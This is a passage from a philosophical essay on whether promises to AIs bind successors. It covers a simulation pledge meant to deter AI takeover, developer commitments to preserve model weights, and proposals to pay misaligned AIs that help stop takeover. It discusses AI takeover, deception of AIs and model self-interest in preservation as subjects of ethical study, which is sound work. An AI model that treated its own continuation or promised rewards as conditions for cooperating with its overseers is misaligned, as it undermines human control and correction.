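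A promise to someone who doesn't exist yet can make sense. Suppose a woman puts up a sign by a broken footbridge, promising £500 from her estate to whoever repairs it after her death, and her executors set the money aside. Twenty-five years later, a man born after she died sees the sign and repairs the bridge. Most people would say the executors should pay him.

But a simulated AI may never see anything Ines wrote. It would read a pledge by someone who seems to live in its own world but is part of the simulation. Matolcsi would prefer that actors play the simulated people or that those people have no experiences. If the simulators copied Ines's pledge word for word from their archives, the AI reads her words much as we read a dead person's letter in a printed book. If they invented the whole world, no dead person made the promise, so the simulators have no promise to inherit. Matolcsi accepts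 that an AI shouldn't expect him personally to run its simulation. It would have to rely on unknown beings with similar principles.

### What the simulators would owe

The simulators' own conduct is a better reason to think they owe the AI something, and it would apply even if Ines had never lived. They created the AI, put the pledge where the AI would read it, knew the AI might believe it, and watched the AI act on that belief. They have come close to making the promise themselves. On the assurance and reliance accounts of promising, their leading the AI to expect payment matters much more than the fact that Ines wrote the pledge.

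The simulators might object that they were only studying history and included the pledge because it was part of the past. A museum that displays an 1890 reward poster for a lost dog doesn't owe anyone the reward. But if the museum rebuilt an entire street of 1890, brought a man there asleep, and let him spend a week searching for the dog, it ought at least to make up for his wasted week. Simulators who deceive an AI about its entire world have a similar obligation to it.

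The simulators owe the AI ten planets if they must provide what the pledge offered, but they may owe much less if they must only make up for what the AI lost by relying on it. The simulated Earth was worth nothing outside the simulation, and refusing would have gained the AI only a computer. But the AI also permanently rewrote its own code, and it keeps that change when it leaves the simulation. The simulators might repair this loss by offering to reverse the change, though they would probably first want to be sure that the AI couldn't reach any real people.

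All this assumes that an AI can be owed something. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, the AI executive Suleyman (2026) argues that AIs have no feelings, rights or innate preferences. If that remains true of future AIs, the simulators wrong nobody by keeping the planets. On Riedener and Schwind's account, the promise would also have no point, because the simulators could do nothing for the AI's sake. The pledge might still influence an AI, since a system that behaves as if it wants planets may respond to the expected gain even if it feels nothing.

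Matolcsi, by contrast, thinks simulators should do everything they can to ensure that the beings they create are eventually glad to exist. Even an AI that refused to cooperate would then have a claim to decent treatment, without any promise. This view conflicts somewhat with his suggestion that simulators might tamper with an AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chances of success. He is unsure whether such tampering would be permissible. It would also give AIs a reason to lower q, since people who are willing to deceive them about so much else may be lying about the planets too.

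But Ines's successors are most likely to break the pledge by never running the simulations, and then no simulated AI exists for them to wrong. Similarly, a couple who promise to give their first child a house don't wrong any child if they decide not to have children. People in worlds that an AI took over might have lived if more civilizations had run simulations, but Ines promised those people nothing. Perhaps she promised her friends that she would arrange the simulations, but her friends are dead too.

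So there is a fairly strong case that anyone who runs such a simulation should give the promised reward, but a much weaker case that anyone has to run one. This is a serious gap in the plan, because p depends on how many simulations people run.

### Can the pledge be inherited?

The gap would close if Ines's successors had inherited a duty to run the simulations, which might happen through property, an office, membership of a lasting body or their own agreement. Property could pass on the duty only if Ines had something to leave. Matolcsi imagines a future in which the people now alive divide the universe between them. If eight billion people took equal shares, 80 of them would together own one hundred-millionth, which he thinks might be enough. If those 80 left their shares on condition that their heirs carried out the plan, the heirs could fairly be held to it, as Locke's son could if he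 wanted his father's land. But Ines died in 2070 without owning any planets, and her promise created no claim on any that her descendants later acquired by their own efforts.

Madison's argument that the living owe something for what the dead did for them doesn't make the pledge binding either. The people able to keep the pledge live in a world that didn't need it, because the AI they built shared their values. Any benefit went to people in other worlds. Ines may have done a lot for her descendants in other ways, such as by working on AI safety, but then they would owe her thanks for that work, and they could show it without simulating anyone.

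No one holds an office that comes with the duty, either. If Ines had set up a foundation to carry out the plan, its later directors would be in Colin's position at the press. But under English law, a trust to reward simulated AIs might well fail for the same reason as Shaw's trust for a new alphabet, since its purpose may not be charitable and no AI could go to court to enforce it.

Humanity is a lasting body of a sort, but like Mara's family it has no way to decide as a group. People also dispute whether anyone has the authority to pledge on humanity's behalf. Ines can give her own word and encourage others to give theirs, but even if a million people did so separately, their promises would still be private.

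The remaining possible source of obligation is the successors' own agreement. They would be bound if they read the pledge and adopted it, and nearly bound if they ran the simulations and showed the pledge to an AI. Until then, they are free to do neither.

Thompson's argument from consistency might give them a reason to take part, if they make commitments that they expect people to honour a million years later. But they could still ask whether they could fairly impose the same pledge on their own successors. They probably could if it takes one hundred-millionth of their resources. If the failures greatly outnumber the survivors and keeping the pledge would take most of what they have, imposing it would be unfair, and under Thompson's argument they could refuse.

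A private simulation pledge has no money set aside, no outside enforcer and, unlike the old promises that successors kept, no lasting institution behind it. Its claimants will exist only if the people meant to keep the pledge decide to create them, and they would then live inside those people's computers. Unlike the Civil War veterans, they could not vote against anyone who broke the pledge. However, like the Canandaigua cloth, the pledge could be very cheap to keep.

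### Promises by companies that build AI

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has made written commitments about its models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also promises to interview each model about its preferences when withdrawing it and to keep a record, though it doesn't commit to acting on those preferences. According to The Decoder, the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 repeats the pledge to preserve the weights.

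The same month, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder's *Anthropic can’t stop humanizing its AI models* reports that Anthropic made an exception for Opus 3 to its usual practice of shutting old models down entirely, but made no similar commitment for future models.

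If everyone who approved Anthropic's promise to keep the weights died tomorrow, it would still bind the company, just as Mara's promise as director would still bind her press. But the promise is only certain to last as long as Anthropic does. The words "at minimum" allow for a longer period without making anyone responsible for keeping the weights after the company ends.

What happens to the weights would depend on how Anthropic is sold or wound up. If new owners buy its shares, the company continues and so does its promise. If a buyer takes only the models and equipment, it acquires the weights but may not take on the promise unless the sale contract includes it. If the company fails, whoever winds it up has to pay its creditors, and a model isn't a creditor. That person might sell the weights to the highest bidder or delete them to save storage costs.

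The Dutch bond avoided this fate because a legal successor took over the water board's debts. A developer could give its models similar protection by depositing copies of the weights with an archive, along with enough money to store them. It could also require any buyer to adopt the promise. Either step would pass the duty to someone else before the developer disappeared.

*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organization Forethought, proposes wider commitments for an imaginary developer called MAGMA. The policy is meant to let AIs trust a company that offers them a deal. They now have good reason not to, because developers often deceive them in tests and no law protects them from fraud. MAGMA would reserve special markers for statements in which it promised not to deceive its models, with two stated exceptions, and an officer would check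 every quarter how staff had used the markers. This policy is nearly the opposite of the simulation pledge, which works only if an AI can't tell whether its world is real.

The draft is more cautious about payment. MAGMA "intends" to compensate AIs for harm they suffer by helping it, if it can do so without significantly harming its other interests, but it makes no firm commitment. It would keep the weights, and in some cases the records of what it told a model, so that somebody could pay later. If MAGMA closed, the records would still be evidence of a claim, but there would be nobody to pay it. Forethought recommends that any real policy state how firmly the company is committed to each part and what it would take to change that part. The policy could also state who takes over the records and claims if the company closes.

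The proposal *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* would reward AIs whose goals differ from ours but which help people stay in control. It expects people to pay partly because the dangerous period may end within a few decades, while many of the promisors are still alive. It concedes that by then they may no longer want to pay, or another group may have taken power. It recommends putting the promises in writing, setting money aside, and making smaller payments early so that AIs can see people keeping their word. A separate fund would be especially useful if the promisors died sooner than expected.

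Successors would have a stronger reason to keep this promise than to keep Ines's. Suppose a company promises to reward an AI for revealing another AI's plan to seize power, and in 2030 the AI does so. The company closes in 2060, and by 2200 everyone who worked there is dead. The people alive then never promised the AI anything, but they still control their own world partly because of what it did, so Madison's condition applies to them in a way that it never applied to the simulators. They have benefited from somebody else's promise, and the AI has not been rewarded. They could still reward it directly if somebody had kept its weights.
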